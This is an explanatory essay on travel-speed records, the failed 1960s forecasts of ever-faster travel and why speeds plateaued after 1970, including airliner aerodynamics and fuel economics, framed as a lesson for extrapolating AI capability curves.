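# The 1960s forecasts of ever-faster human travel, the plateau after 1970, and what they imply for AI capability curves

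## Human travel speed up to 1969 and how trend curves are drawn

In 1830 the fastest travellers moved at roughly 30 miles per hour, on horseback or behind one of the first steam locomotives. In 1969 astronauts returning from the Moon reached 24,791 mph. Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s plotted the speeds in between, saw exponential or faster growth, and projected routine hypersonic and orbital travel. But after about 1970, top speeds stopped rising for airliners, military aircraft and crewed spacecraft. The episode now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because AI capability has also followed steep, fairly regular curves, and people disagree about how far those curves can safely be extended.

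### The record from the horse to the Moon flights

The table gives record speeds, the highest that any crewed vehicle had reached at the time, even if only once. Service speeds, at which vehicles in regular use normally travel, are a separate and much lower series.

| Year | Vehicle | km/h | mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | Galloping horse; early steam locomotive | about 48 | about 30 |
| 1903 | AEG electric railcar, Germany | 210 | 131 |
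| 1911 | Blitzen Benz racing car | 228 | 142 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1, propeller aircraft | 429 | 267 |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72, propeller seaplane | 709 | 441 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor, jet | 976 | 606 |
| 1947 | Bell X-1, rocket plane | 1,434 | 891 |
| 1956 | Bell X-2, rocket plane | 3,370 | 2,094 |
| 1961 | Vostok 1, first crewed orbital flight | about 28,000 | about 17,400 |
| 1969 | Apollo 10, return from the Moon | 39,897 | 24,791 |

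Some of these entries are less certain than they look. A good racehorse can sprint at 40 mph. The Meteor held the official record, but a German pilot had secretly flown a Messerschmitt rocket fighter at 624 mph in 1941. Even the last row has two published values. NASA's *Apollo 10 Clears the Way for the first Moon Landing* gives the 24,791 mph used here, while Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed achieved by humans* gives 24,816. Discrepancies of this size are too small to see on a curve that climbs more than 800-fold.

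### Exponential growth on a logarithmic scale

On ordinary graph paper the table is nearly useless. If 25,000 mph sits 30 centimetres up the page, the 1934 seaplane sits half a centimetre above the axis, and the whole history of railways, cars and propellers looks like a flat line. A logarithmic scale gives equal ratios equal distances, so the step from 30 to 300 mph takes up as much paper as the step from 300 to 3,000. Exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage per period, then appears as a straight line. In symbols,

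v(t) = v₀ · e^(rt)

where v₀ is the starting speed, r the yearly growth rate and t the number of years elapsed. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by r.

Going from 30 mph to 24,791 mph takes 9.7 doublings. Spread over 139 years, that makes one doubling every 14 years or so, or growth of about 4.8 percent a year. (This is the continuous rate r; compounded once a year it comes to just under 5 percent.)

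The speed record doubled about every 34 years between 1830 and 1903, every 16 years between 1903 and 1947, and every 4.6 years between 1947 and 1969. This growth was faster than exponential, so the points curve upward even on a logarithmic scale. Any forecast therefore depends heavily on which period is extended. If the average rate for the whole 139 years had continued after 1969, people would reach the speed of light around 2180, but at the postwar rate they would reach it in about 2036. The Technium's *Plateau of Progress* describes a slide by George Whitesides, then chief executive of the spaceflight company Virgin Galactic, that projects light speed by 2060 if tenfold increases in speed resume.

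The rise was also uneven, so a smooth line through the data is the forecaster's summary. AI Impacts, a research group that collects long-run technology data to inform forecasts of AI, compiled the fastest passenger crossings of the Atlantic and found seven jumps worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, averaged 106 knots and was worth about 350 years of progress at the rate ships had set. Concorde in 1973 and the SR-71 reconnaissance jet in 1974 were worth about 20 years each.

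Trend extrapolation is forecasting by continuing a fitted curve. In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 survey for NATO's aerospace research advisory group, Hetman called it the most popular method in the field and noted that some people considered it naive. Forecasters who use it assume that whatever drove past progress will continue with little change. Hetman advised them to "get behind the trend", identify the factors that produced it, and attach a warning to the forecast if any of those factors showed signs of changing.

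### The logistic curve

Growth that runs into a limit needs a different formula. The logistic curve, also called an S-curve or sigmoid, starts like an exponential and then flattens toward a ceiling:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the midpoint, when y reaches half of L. The growth rate at any moment is k(1 − y/L), which is almost exactly k while y is a tiny fraction of L and falls as y approaches L.

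This is a difficult problem for anyone forecasting from early data. Three possible futures for a quantity that starts at 10, with k at 5 percent a year, illustrate the problem.

| Curve | Value after 40 years | Value after 120 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, no ceiling | 74 | 4,034 |
| Logistic, ceiling at 10,000 | 73 | 2,877 |
| Logistic, ceiling at 1,000 | 69 | 803 |

Nobody could tell the curves apart at year 40 with any realistic scatter in the measurements, but by year 120 the highest is five times the lowest. The data up to year 40 therefore can't determine the ceiling, so it has to come from another source, usually physics or a guess.

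One of Hetman's charts is a good test of the physics option. It fits a growth curve of this family to the speeds of US combat aircraft and takes orbital velocity, 17,400 mph, as the natural limit. (Apollo 10 circled the Earth at 25,593 feet per second, or about 17,450 mph, according to NASA.) The choice is reasonable, since a vehicle at that speed stays up without wings and is no longer an aircraft in any useful sense. But the official speed record for a crewed jet was then 2,193 mph, and it still is. At that speed, one eighth of the limit, a logistic curve should still be growing at 87 percent of its early rate. Although orbital velocity is a real limit, something else stopped combat aircraft from getting faster.

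### The envelope curve

Forecasters in the 1960s knew that individual technologies saturate. To account for this, they drew an envelope curve along the tops of the performance curves of successive technologies that serve the same function, such as aircraft and spacecraft.

1. Plot the piston-engined aircraft. Their official record was 171 mph in 1920, 441 in 1934 and 469 in 1939. Then the curve bends over, because propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. In 2017 a modified wartime fighter managed 532 mph, a gain of 13 percent in 78 years.
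2. Add the jets, which begin at 606 mph in 1945, pass 1,132 in 1956 and 2,070 in 1965, and end at 2,193 in 1976.
3. Add the rockets: 624 mph in 1941, 891 in 1947, 2,094 in 1956, then the leap to orbit in 1961 and the Moon flights at the end of the decade.
4. Draw one smooth line that touches each S-curve near its upper part and passes on to the next. Every curve underneath flattens, or eventually will, while the line on top keeps climbing.

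Hetman explains that the method assumes technological change is a continuous process of substitution, in which the newest system takes over before the old one has exhausted its possibilities. If that holds, the forecaster can ignore the saturation of any single technology and doesn't need to know what the next one will be. This is the method's great attraction but also its weakness, because the trend curve has no basis for continuing upward if no successor arrives. The speed envelope in Hetman's survey runs from 1750 to 2000, and its upper end has labels for nuclear rockets and for interplanetary and interstellar spacecraft, none of which has ever carried a person.

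It is also hard to decide which technologies serve "the same function". If the function is moving a person as fast as possible by any means, jets never reach the envelope, because from 1941 onward some rocket-powered vehicle had always gone faster. Jets belong on the curve only if the function includes something like taking off from a runway and flying a useful distance. But that definition excludes the X-1 and X-2, because a bomber carried them aloft and they flew under power for only minutes. Mixing the two definitions produces a continuous curve that doesn't describe any single kind of travel.

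Hetman had mild reservations about the technique. He expected an envelope to become a logistic curve in the long run, and he noted that writers on the subject had been reusing the same examples for ten years.

### Mach number

Aviation writers usually give high speeds as Mach numbers. NASA defines the Mach number as the speed of an object divided by the speed of sound in the gas around it. Flight is subsonic below Mach 1, supersonic above it, and hypersonic above Mach 5. Drag rises sharply near Mach 1, so aircraft do not cruise there. Between Mach 3 and Mach 5, heating of the airframe becomes a major design problem, and beyond Mach 5 engineers must also account for the chemistry of the hot air.

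The speed of sound depends on temperature, so a Mach number has no fixed equivalent in miles per hour. Sound travels at about 761 mph at sea level on a standard day and about 661 mph between 36,000 and 60,000 feet, according to Infoplease's *The Speed of Sound*. Chuck Yeager made the first supersonic flight in October 1947, reaching Mach 1.06 at 43,000 feet in the Bell X-1. Guinness World Records' *First supersonic flight* converts that to about 700 mph, which would have been subsonic at sea level.

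Mach numbers can be very misleading for spacecraft. The crew of Artemis II, NASA's 2026 flight around the Moon, re-entered at 24,664 mph. collectSPACE's *Artemis II crew flew fast, earned patch* (2026) explains that this is Mach 32 by the speed of sound at sea level, but close to Mach 39 in the thin, cold air where the capsule was flying. NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* converted the Mach 38.89 shown on the capsule's displays to 29,839 mph, which would have broken the Apollo record by about 5,000 mph. That conversion is valid only for the speed of sound at sea level, so the official 24,664 mph is the figure to use.

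### Where each class levelled off

By the mid-1970s, all the main classes of fast vehicle had stopped getting faster. The airliner figure below is a service speed and the other two are records.

| Class | Fastest vehicle | Speed | When | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Concorde | about 2,180 km/h (1,350 mph) | In service from 1976 | Retired in 2003 with no successor as fast |
| Military aircraft | SR-71 | 3,530 km/h (2,193 mph) | July 1976 | Official record for crewed jets still stands |
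| Crewed spacecraft | Apollo 10 | 39,897 km/h (24,791 mph) | May 1969 | Artemis II came closest, in April 2026 |

Experimental aircraft fit the same dates. The X-15 rocket plane flew at Mach 6.7, or 4,520 mph, in October 1967, and the Air Force Flight Test Center's *X-15 Human Speed Record* still lists that as the highest speed of any crewed airplane. The speeds of ordinary subsonic airliners may have levelled off even earlier. AI Impacts points out that the airliner that set the record for the fastest subsonic Atlantic crossing in 1979 dated from 1965.

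A flat stretch in a record does not by itself prove that progress has ended. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examined eleven long data series, from tractor efficiency to particle accelerators, and identified 18 plateaus by eye. They lasted 21 years on average, and many were followed by renewed growth. The land speed record plateaued for 12 years from 1909, 24 years from 1939 and 27 years from 1970, before a jet-powered car broke the sound barrier in 1997. The longest plateau was in the greatest altitude people had reached, which had lasted 53 years and was still continuing when the page was published. Artemis II ended it in April 2026 by travelling 252,756 miles from Earth, but missed the human speed record by 127 mph on the way home.

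## The speed forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s

Most of the people who forecast transport speeds in the 1950s and 1960s worked for the American military or its suppliers. According to a National Academies history, technology forecasting became a structured discipline only after the Second World War, because the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily. By 1960 aerospace manufacturers were forecasting too. Their trade association, AIA, pointed out in its *Aerospace Forecast of Technical Requirements* (1960) that people would enter space only sixty years after American aviation began, and took this as a sign of how fast technical capability was advancing.

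Ralph Lenz did much of the early work on method. He wrote his MIT master's thesis, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting* (1959), under Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics. In 1971 the National Materials Advisory Board listed him in the development planning office of the Air Force's Aeronautical Systems Division in Ohio. Jantsch (1967), in *Technological forecasting in perspective*, surveyed the field for the OECD in 401 pages, 54 of them bibliography. He separated exploratory forecasts, which carry present trends forward, from normative ones, which start from a goal and work back to the developments it would require. Isenson (1966), of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, observed in *Technological Forecasting in Perspective* that government and industry leaders were using the term "technological forecasting" more and more, with little agreement on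 what it meant.

### The Air Force curve of 1953

The most impressive success claimed for a speed curve is a prediction of Sputnik. G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer who had worked at the White Sands missile range, made the claim in his 1961 article "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", excerpted as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*. He wrote that in 1953 members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speed of vehicles against time and predicted from the curve that vehicles would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity soon afterwards. Sputnik reached orbit in October 1957, and the Soviet probe Luna 1 reached escape velocity in January 1959.

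Stine told this story after both events, while working closely with Colonel William O. Davis, a former chief of the same Air Force office. By his account, the officers drew the curve to convince people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should act, so they were promoting a programme as well as making a forecast. We could confirm what they predicted only by seeing the 1953 drawing itself.

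Arithmetic gives some reason for doubt. Stine has aircraft reaching Mach 1 in 1947 and Mach 2 in 1952, which is one doubling in five years. (Scott Crossfield actually made the first Mach 2 flight in November 1953.) Orbital velocity is about 13 times Mach 2, or 3.7 more doublings, so at the same pace aircraft would reach it in 1971. Using unmanned rockets instead moves the date up only to about 1965, since the German V-2 reached about 3,500 mph in 1944 and an American two-stage rocket reached 5,150 mph in 1949. To arrive at 1957, the officers would have had to draw a line that steepened sharply beyond the last data point. They may well have done so, perhaps because they knew about work on long-range missiles, in which case the date came from that knowledge and the curve was a way of presenting it.

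### Stine's near-infinite speeds

Stine's own forecast went much further. He started with a person walking at 4 mph in 30,000 BC and a horse galloping at 30 mph in 2000 BC, then added ships, locomotives, aeroplanes and rockets. Some of the points were rough, such as ships reaching 40 mph by 1800, well beyond any sailing ship of that date. But he recognised the envelope pattern, in which each device's speed levels off and a new concept supplies the next jump. He thought aeroplane speeds were already levelling off after Mach 2 and that ballistic vehicles were taking over.

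He then plotted the curve on three kinds of graph paper. On ordinary paper it looked flat until recent years and then shot upward. It still bent upward when he used a logarithmic scale for speed, and even when he added a "reverse-log" scale for time. He concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and said that this might be too conservative.

A reverse-log scale presumably gives equal ratios of time remaining before some future date T equal distances on the page. A straight line on such paper has the formula

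v(t) = C / (T − t)^n

where C is a constant and n sets how steeply the speed climbs as T approaches. An exponential gives a finite speed at every date, however fast it grows. This curve goes to infinity at T. With T set to 1982, a curve of this kind that passes through the records of 891 mph in 1947 and 17,400 mph in 1961 has n = 5.8. It then requires about 280,000 mph in 1969, eleven times the speed of Apollo 10, and passes the speed of light in 1978.

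Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would travel that fast. He reasoned that a major scientific breakthrough must therefore be coming within twenty years, possibly a new space drive or an antigravity machine. He took the curve as evidence that somebody would invent the necessary device, whereas the lack of a plausible device is normally a reason to distrust the curve. Hetman reported that some forecasters similarly thought envelope curves could help them foresee breakthroughs.

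The energy required made travel near the speed of light hopeless in any case. In *STINE*, a 1997 mailing-list post, the science fiction writer Damien Broderick put the kinetic energy of a 100-ton ship at 99.99 percent of the speed of light at more than 220 million megatons of TNT. The relativistic formula, (γ − 1)mc² with γ about 70.7, gives roughly 150 million, which is still about a thousand years of the world's present energy use. Stine's forecasts would have allowed for this, since on another of his curves each person would control as much energy as the entire Sun generates by 1981. On yet another, anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

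It is hard to know how seriously Stine meant the article. Broderick called it a deliberately provocative slap at other science fiction writers, and Stine left out the most extravagant curves when he wrote a sequel in the 1980s. But when Broderick asked him about the failed predictions in 1996, Stine replied only that science fiction was still too conservative. Either way, the article is an example of a forecaster fitting a curve to an accelerating series and then letting the fit override everything else.

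### Constant growth to the speed of light

An exponential is the more cautious choice. From 1961, when the record stood at 17,400 mph, a curve growing at a constant rate r reaches light speed in the year

t = 1961 + ln(c / 17,400) / r

where c is 670.6 million mph. The logarithm is 10.56, so only r remains to be chosen. Each row of the table takes r as the average growth rate between one earlier record and 1961.

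| First record used | Speed (mph) | Growth per year | Doubling time | Light speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1830, horse or locomotive | 30 | 4.9% | 14.3 years | 2178 |
| 1903, electric railcar | 131 | 8.4% | 8.2 years | 2086 |
| 1947, Bell X-1 | 891 | 21% | 3.3 years | 2011 |
| 1956, Bell X-2 | 2,094 | 42% | 1.6 years | 1986 |

Starting the trend in 1947 instead of 1830 brings the date forward by 167 years, but it is still later than Stine's date of 1982. Even the most extreme choice, which assumes that speed keeps growing as it did in the five years from the X-2 to Vostok 1, gives a date after 1982.

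### Lenz's charts of aircraft speed

Lenz's approach was more disciplined, because he gave his curve a ceiling. Hetman's 1977 survey reprints two of his speed charts. The first is the chart of US combat aircraft approaching orbital velocity. Beside an exponential it has a logistic labelled as a biological analogy, since an animal population can grow along the same curve as it fills its habitat. The constants on the chart are L = 17,400 mph, a = 140 and b = 0.652, with x counted in decades from 1920. In the standard form these give

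y = L / (1 + a·e^(−bx))

That formula matches the drawing. It gives 235 mph in 1930, near the bottom left corner of a chart whose scale begins at 200, and then climbs toward the line marked as the natural limit. It reaches its midpoint in 1996, when it predicts that combat aircraft would fly at 8,700 mph. A plain exponential with the same early growth rate would have reached orbital velocity that year.

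The official speed records for crewed jets make a good test, although a few of the record holders were research or reconnaissance aircraft.

| Year | Lenz's logistic (mph) | Official record (mph) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 612 | 606 | +1% |
| 1956 | 1,209 | 1,132 | +7% |
| 1965 | 2,060 | 2,070 | less than 1% |
| 1976 | 3,755 | 2,193 | +71% |
| 2026 | 15,270 | 2,193 | +596% |

Lenz's curve was almost exactly right for twenty years. Within another eleven years it was too high by more than two thirds, and the error has grown steadily since. The curve gives about 2,700 mph for 1970, 4,600 for 1980 and 9,900 for 2000. Lenz used an S-curve, so this failure was not caused by using an exponential instead, which is how people sometimes explain the failure of the speed forecasts. The curve's ceiling was eight times too high, and the good fit up to 1965 did not reveal this.

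The second chart plots transport aircraft beside combat aircraft, with the transports following the same path some years later. Forecasters used a technique called trend correlation, in which they measured the lag between a leading technology and a following one, then used the leader's past to predict how the follower would develop. Hetman warned that the lag is difficult to measure because the two kinds of machine rarely reach exactly the same level of performance.

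The lag between fighters and airliners was growing. The Meteor fighter set its 606 mph record in 1945, and airlines began flying the Boeing 707 at nearly that speed in 1958, about 13 years later. Fighters capable of Mach 2 entered service in 1958, and Concorde followed in 1976, after 18 years. The chart's labels at Mach 2.2 and Mach 2.7 match the design speeds of Concorde and of the supersonic airliner that Boeing planned but never built. By the late 1960s, combat aircraft had nearly stopped getting faster, so users of trend correlation could have inferred that airliners would eventually stop getting faster too.

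### Boeing's forecast for airliners

Aircraft manufacturers made a different kind of forecast because they had to consider what airlines would buy. The Boeing engineers Goodmanson and Romberg (1962) wrote *Trends in Commercial Air Transport* soon after the first jets entered airline service. On their chart, cruising speed rises steadily through the propeller airliners, jumps with the 707, and jumps again in 1970 with a supersonic transport flying at either Mach 2 or Mach 3. They expected a few such aircraft by 1970 and a need for about 450 by 1975. Concorde entered service in 1976, and airlines flew only 14.

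The number was badly wrong, but much of the reasoning in the paper was good. Goodmanson and Romberg did not expect airliners to keep getting faster after the jump to supersonic flight. They argued that speeds above Mach 3 would save very little time. Flight time is distance divided by speed, so each equal increase in speed saves less time than the one before. On a crossing of 3,000 nautical miles, increasing cruising speed from Mach 2 to Mach 3 saves about 52 minutes, and increasing it to Mach 4 saves another 26. These figures ignore climbing and descending, which take longer for a faster aircraft and reduce the savings further.

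They also compared how much transport each aircraft could provide in a day. A Mach 2 airliner would average 960 knots over a whole flight and fly 8 hours a day. A faster one would average 1,260 knots but fly only 6 hours, because shorter trips do not necessarily leave time for an extra departure. Both would have 130 seats, so the faster aircraft would provide slightly less transport, covering 7,560 nautical miles a day compared with 7,680 for the Mach 2 aircraft.

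The engineers listed other obstacles. At speeds slightly above Mach 2, steel and titanium would have to replace aluminium in the aircraft's structure. Fuel would account for about half of direct operating costs. No American manufacturer could afford to develop the aircraft without government help. The sonic boom, the pressure wave that people on the ground hear when a supersonic aircraft passes, would be strong enough to break some windows even from a cruising height of 70,000 feet. Goodmanson and Romberg thought supersonic flights across the populated United States extremely doubtful. Their estimate of 450 already excluded routes where the boom would be a problem.

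Boeing's engineers identified several of the difficulties but still forecast a large fleet. They assumed the aircraft would be economical on the remaining ocean routes, with operating costs falling as speeds rose toward Mach 2. Their industry's experience also encouraged optimism, as they noted that US air traffic had turned out to be double what a public agency had forecast seven years earlier, in 1950.

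### The envelope and its defenders

The boldest chart in Hetman's survey is the speed envelope, which begins with steam power in the age of the stagecoach and rises through express trains, cars, piston-engined aircraft, gas turbines and missiles. It then continues past orbital velocity and escape velocity to interstellar craft. The survey's chart for combat aircraft, however, treats orbital velocity as a natural limit. Both treatments are defensible, since combat aircraft, unlike "vehicles" in general, have to fly in the atmosphere. But the forecaster sets the ceiling when deciding what to count, before fitting any curve.

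Robert Ayres, a physicist who worked at the Hudson Institute, Herman Kahn's think tank near New York, was the leading defender of envelope curves. He later wrote a textbook, *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* (1969). In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) recalled arguing mainly that the economy has a great deal of inertia, so the future is more likely to continue past trends than to break with them. Hetman also named inertia as the assumption behind envelope curves. By 2006, Ayres had stopped taking exponential growth for granted.

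In a general defence of extrapolation, the Hudson Institute argued that forecasters should extend the current trend, including its rate of innovation. On this view, specialists who ask how much faster a propeller can go will forecast a plateau, because they know the limits of propellers and have not yet seen a jet. An amateur who extends the trend line with a ruler does better, because the line's slope already reflects earlier inventions. According to the institute, journalists and social commentators using simple extrapolation had in many cases forecast better than very skilled scientists and engineers.

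This is surprisingly accurate for jets. The official speed record rose from 171 mph in 1920 to 469 mph in 1939, entirely with propeller aircraft, which is growth of 5.3 percent a year. A forecaster in 1939 who knew nothing about jet engines and extended that rate would have predicted 645 mph for 1945 and 1,157 mph for 1956. The actual records were 606 and 1,132 mph. Propellers reached their limit, but jets replaced them and the record kept rising at nearly the same rate.

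Orbital flight is a much weaker example. The same line gives about 1,500 mph for 1961, and Yuri Gagarin flew at more than eleven times that speed. Forecasters could say that the envelope anticipated orbital flight only if they had drawn it curving upward, and the accelerating curves that matched 1961 were the most wrong by 1970. Inertia from budgets, factories and trained engineers may keep a trend going for some years, but it gives no reason to expect that another technology will replace the current one.

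Forecasters did not agree on why the method should work. A Government of Canada (1974) text used speed trends and envelope curves for computer memory as examples, and justified them by citing finite physical constraints on technology. Stine held nearly the opposite view, that the curve itself showed people would overcome whatever constraints they then knew about.

### The record of excessive caution

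An editor's introduction to Stine's article collects several forecasts from the years around Sputnik in which experts were too cautious. Their errors were the best argument for the bold forecasters.

| Forecaster and date | First person in space or orbit | First person on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| I. M. Levitt, planetarium director, shortly after Sputnik | 1968 | About 2000 |
| *Look* magazine, pooled scientific opinion, early 1958 | 1970–1980 | 1990s |
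| Stine, about 1958 | 1967 | No date given |
| *Look* magazine, pooled expert opinion, January 1960 | End of 1961 | 1967–1969 |
| What happened | April 1961 | July 1969 |

The scientists' pooled forecast from early 1958 was wrong by at least nine years about orbit and at least two decades about the Moon. Stine later accused everyone else of being too conservative, but his own forecast was six years too late. Only the 1960 forecast did well, and by then the United States had an astronaut programme with hardware under construction.

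Clauser (1967), in *Conservatives*, a passage from a National Academy of Sciences study, drew a general rule from this experience. He wrote that studies of future aircraft speeds, engine powers and radar ranges had invariably proved too conservative whenever someone checked them later. He attributed this to engineers facing immediate problems so formidable that they imagine a natural barrier ahead and expect progress to flatten off "much as a biological population comes into equilibrium with its environment", the same analogy Lenz had used.

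The rule fitted the years in which Clauser and his colleagues had learned it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year up to the last record set before 1956, and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. Any forecast that extended the older rate was far too low within months. But cautious forecasts will nearly always look worst when they are checked during an acceleration, whatever happens next. Clauser published in 1967, the year the X-15 set the airplane speed record that still stands.

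### Those who expected a levelling off

Some writers in the 1960s expected the curves to bend. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, argued in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that science had grown exponentially for about three centuries and could not continue, because it would eventually need more scientists than there were people. He expected growth to follow a logistic curve and thought the bend was near. Price was writing about the number of scientists and their papers and made no forecast about vehicles, but his argument still bears on speed. An envelope curve keeps rising only if new inventions keep arriving, and he expected the effort behind invention to stop growing exponentially. He also allowed that a new logistic curve could start where an old one flattened, the same possibility that Ayres relied on.

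In "What We Must Do", published in *Science* in 1969, the biophysicist John Platt estimated that travel had become about a hundred times faster in a century, and listed even larger gains in communication, data handling and weapons. He argued that many of these changes were approaching natural limits and that the S-curve was beginning to level off. His timing was almost perfect for travel speed, as Apollo 10 had set the human speed record that May. He was much too early about data handling, as computers have since become many orders of magnitude faster. A general expectation that S-curves will flatten was therefore little help in predicting which ones were about to.

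Goodmanson and Romberg had better grounds for their more limited forecast. They could say what each extra Mach number would cost an airline and how many minutes it would save a passenger, which a chart of speed against time doesn't show.

Hetman fairly complained that writers on envelope curves had repeated the same examples, including speed, for a decade. A method will always seem to work if its examples can be chosen after the fact, so readers need to know how many other envelopes forecasters drew and dropped without mention. The speed example was already out of date when Hetman's survey appeared in May 1977, because the SR-71's record of July 1976 fell far below Lenz's curve.

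## Airliner cruise speed since the Boeing 707

The Douglas DC-7, one of the last large propeller airliners, cruised at 555 km/h in 1953. Five years later the Boeing 707 cruised at 897 km/h, a gain of 62 percent. The Airbus A350, which entered service in 2015, cruises at 902 km/h. These figures come from the textbook website Transport Geography. By them, the cruise speed of long-haul airliners rose less than 1 percent in the 57 years after the 707.

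| Aircraft | Entered service | Cruise Mach number | km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | about 0.84 | 897 |
| Boeing 747-100 | 1970 | 0.85 | 907 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 1989 | 0.855 | about 910 |
| Boeing 777 | 1995 | 0.84 | about 890 |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | 0.85 | 902 |
| Airbus A350 | 2015 | 0.85 | 902 |

Most of the Mach numbers come from Traveller's *The fastest passenger planes in the sky* and PlaneFYI's *Cruise Speed*. The 707's Mach number is its cruise speed divided by the speed of sound above 36,000 feet. Published cruise speeds sometimes mix economical and maximum values, so differences of two or three percent mean little. For example, Transport Geography lists 1,030 km/h for the 777, which would be Mach 0.97, faster than the aircraft may legally fly.

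*Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a report by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, shows a slight rise in cruise speeds, from about 450 knots at the start of the jet age to 500 in the late 1990s. The lower figure is closer to the speed of the British Comet than to that of the 707, which flew at 484 knots. On shorter routes, speeds have fallen a little. The Boeing 727 of 1963 cruised at 870 km/h, and today's Airbus A320neo cruises at about 836.

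### Longer scheduled times

Some flights now take considerably longer than they did decades ago. Airlines measure block time, which runs from when an aircraft leaves one gate until it stops at the next. The first three routes below come from Alaska Airlines and Hawaiian Airlines' *Faster flights, fewer delays* (2025). The trade association Airlines for America analysed the other three for *The Difference Between Modern ATC Technology and the Antiquated Equipment We Use* (2017).

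| Route | Earlier time | Later time | Added minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle–San Francisco | 1 h 45 min (1980) | 2 h 15 min (2025) | 30 |
| Seattle–Portland | 35 min (1980) | 60 min (2025) | 25 |
| Seattle–Anchorage | 3 h 15 min (1980) | 3 h 45 min (2025) | 30 |
| Las Vegas–Los Angeles | 58.8 min (1990) | 70.5 min (2015) | 11.7 |
| Washington–New York | 66.6 min (1990) | 78.1 min (2015) | 11.5 |
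| Austin–Houston | 41.7 min (1990) | 48.5 min (2015) | 6.8 |

Anchorage is about eleven times as far from Seattle as Portland is, yet the two flights have lengthened by nearly the same number of minutes. Slower cruising would have added about eleven times as many minutes to the Anchorage flight, so the extra time must come mostly from taxiing, queuing and approach, or from the padding airlines add to their schedules to protect connections. Alaska Airlines and Hawaiian Airlines acknowledge that flights often arrive "early" and then wait for a gate.

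Both documents argue for spending on air traffic control, so their examples are probably among the worst. But scheduled times did get longer, by an average of 0.5 percent a year on about 1,950 American routes between 1996 and 2006.

### The drag rise near the speed of sound

Some of the air around an airliner flying at Mach 0.85 is supersonic. Air speeds up as it passes over the curved top of a wing. At a flight speed well below Mach 1, called the critical Mach number, the fastest of this air reaches the speed of sound. Above that speed, a pocket of supersonic flow forms over the wing and ends in a shock wave, a very thin layer in which the air slows abruptly and its pressure jumps.

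The shock adds drag by turning some of the aircraft's energy into heat. Its jump in pressure can also make the slow-moving air next to the wing break away from the surface, which adds drag by leaving a turbulent wake. Both effects are small at first, but drag starts to climb steeply at a slightly higher speed, called the drag-divergence Mach number. The drag coefficient, which measures drag after allowing for speed, air density and wing area, can rise to more than ten times its low-speed value. It peaks around Mach 1 and starts to fall again above about Mach 1.2.

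Designers can delay this rise by sweeping the wings back, an idea that German researchers began studying in 1935. The strength of the shock depends mainly on the part of the airflow that crosses the wing at right angles to its leading edge:

M⊥ = M · cos Λ

where M is the flight Mach number and Λ is the sweep angle. A 747 has about 37 degrees of sweep, so at Mach 0.855 its wing behaves roughly like a straight wing at Mach 0.68. Real wings benefit less than the formula suggests, and sweep makes a wing heavier and reduces its lift at landing speeds.

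The supercritical wing section delays the rise in drag further. It has a flatter top, a blunter front and more curvature underneath toward the rear. Air accelerates less over the flatter top, so the shock forms later and is weaker.

Airliner designers mostly used this improvement to make aircraft more efficient rather than faster. The 777's wing is swept only 32 degrees, so at Mach 0.84 it meets the air at an effective Mach 0.71. With the 747's sweep, the same wing section would have allowed about Mach 0.89 by this rough formula. Boeing chose a straighter wing because it can be longer and thicker for the same weight.

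### The Breguet range equation

The Breguet equation, named after the French aircraft builder Louis Breguet, relates speed, drag and fuel. In steady level flight the engines' thrust equals the drag, and drag equals the aircraft's weight W divided by its lift-to-drag ratio L/D. An engine that burns c units of fuel per hour for each unit of thrust therefore makes the aircraft lighter at the rate

dW/dt = −c · W / (L/D)

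Adding up the distance flown while the weight falls gives

R = (V / c) · (L/D) · ln(W₀ / W₁)

- R is the distance flown in cruise.
- V is the true airspeed.
- c is the specific fuel consumption, the weight of fuel burned per hour per unit of thrust.
- L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio, lift divided by drag.
- W₀ and W₁ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise.

Speed is in the numerator, so flying faster would increase range if L/D and c stayed the same. This is why early jets gained so much by flying fast. But L/D drops sharply once shock waves form, and the product V · (L/D) / c peaks just before that point.

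Solving for fuel makes it possible to compare speeds on one trip:

Fuel = W₁ · (e^(cR / (V · L/D)) − 1)

This example assumes an airliner roughly the size of a 787 that weighs 180 tonnes at the end of a 3,450-mile flight from London to New York. Its c is 0.54 per hour, and its most fuel-efficient speed is Mach 0.82, where L/D is 19. PlaneFYI defines long-range cruise as the faster speed at which an aircraft keeps 99 percent of its maximum range, typically 3 to 5 percent above the most efficient speed. The second row applies that definition with a 4 percent increase in speed. The third row increases speed by another 4 percent and assumes that shock waves cut L/D to 15.5.

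| Cruise Mach number | Speed (mph) | L/D | Time | Fuel (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 542 | 19.0 | 6 h 22 min | 35.7 |
| 0.853 | 564 | 18.1 | 6 h 07 min | 36.1 |
| 0.887 | 586 | 15.5 | 5 h 53 min | 41.0 |

The first increase saves 15 minutes and burns an extra 0.4 tonnes of fuel. The second saves 14 minutes and burns an extra 4.9 tonnes, about twelve times as much. These figures ignore wind, climb and descent, and the last row depends on the assumed L/D, but any airliner has a similar steep rise in fuel use near this speed.

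### How airlines choose a speed

An airline also pays for time, because crew wages, maintenance and the aircraft itself all cost money by the hour. The part of a trip's cost that depends on speed is

C = p · F + k · T

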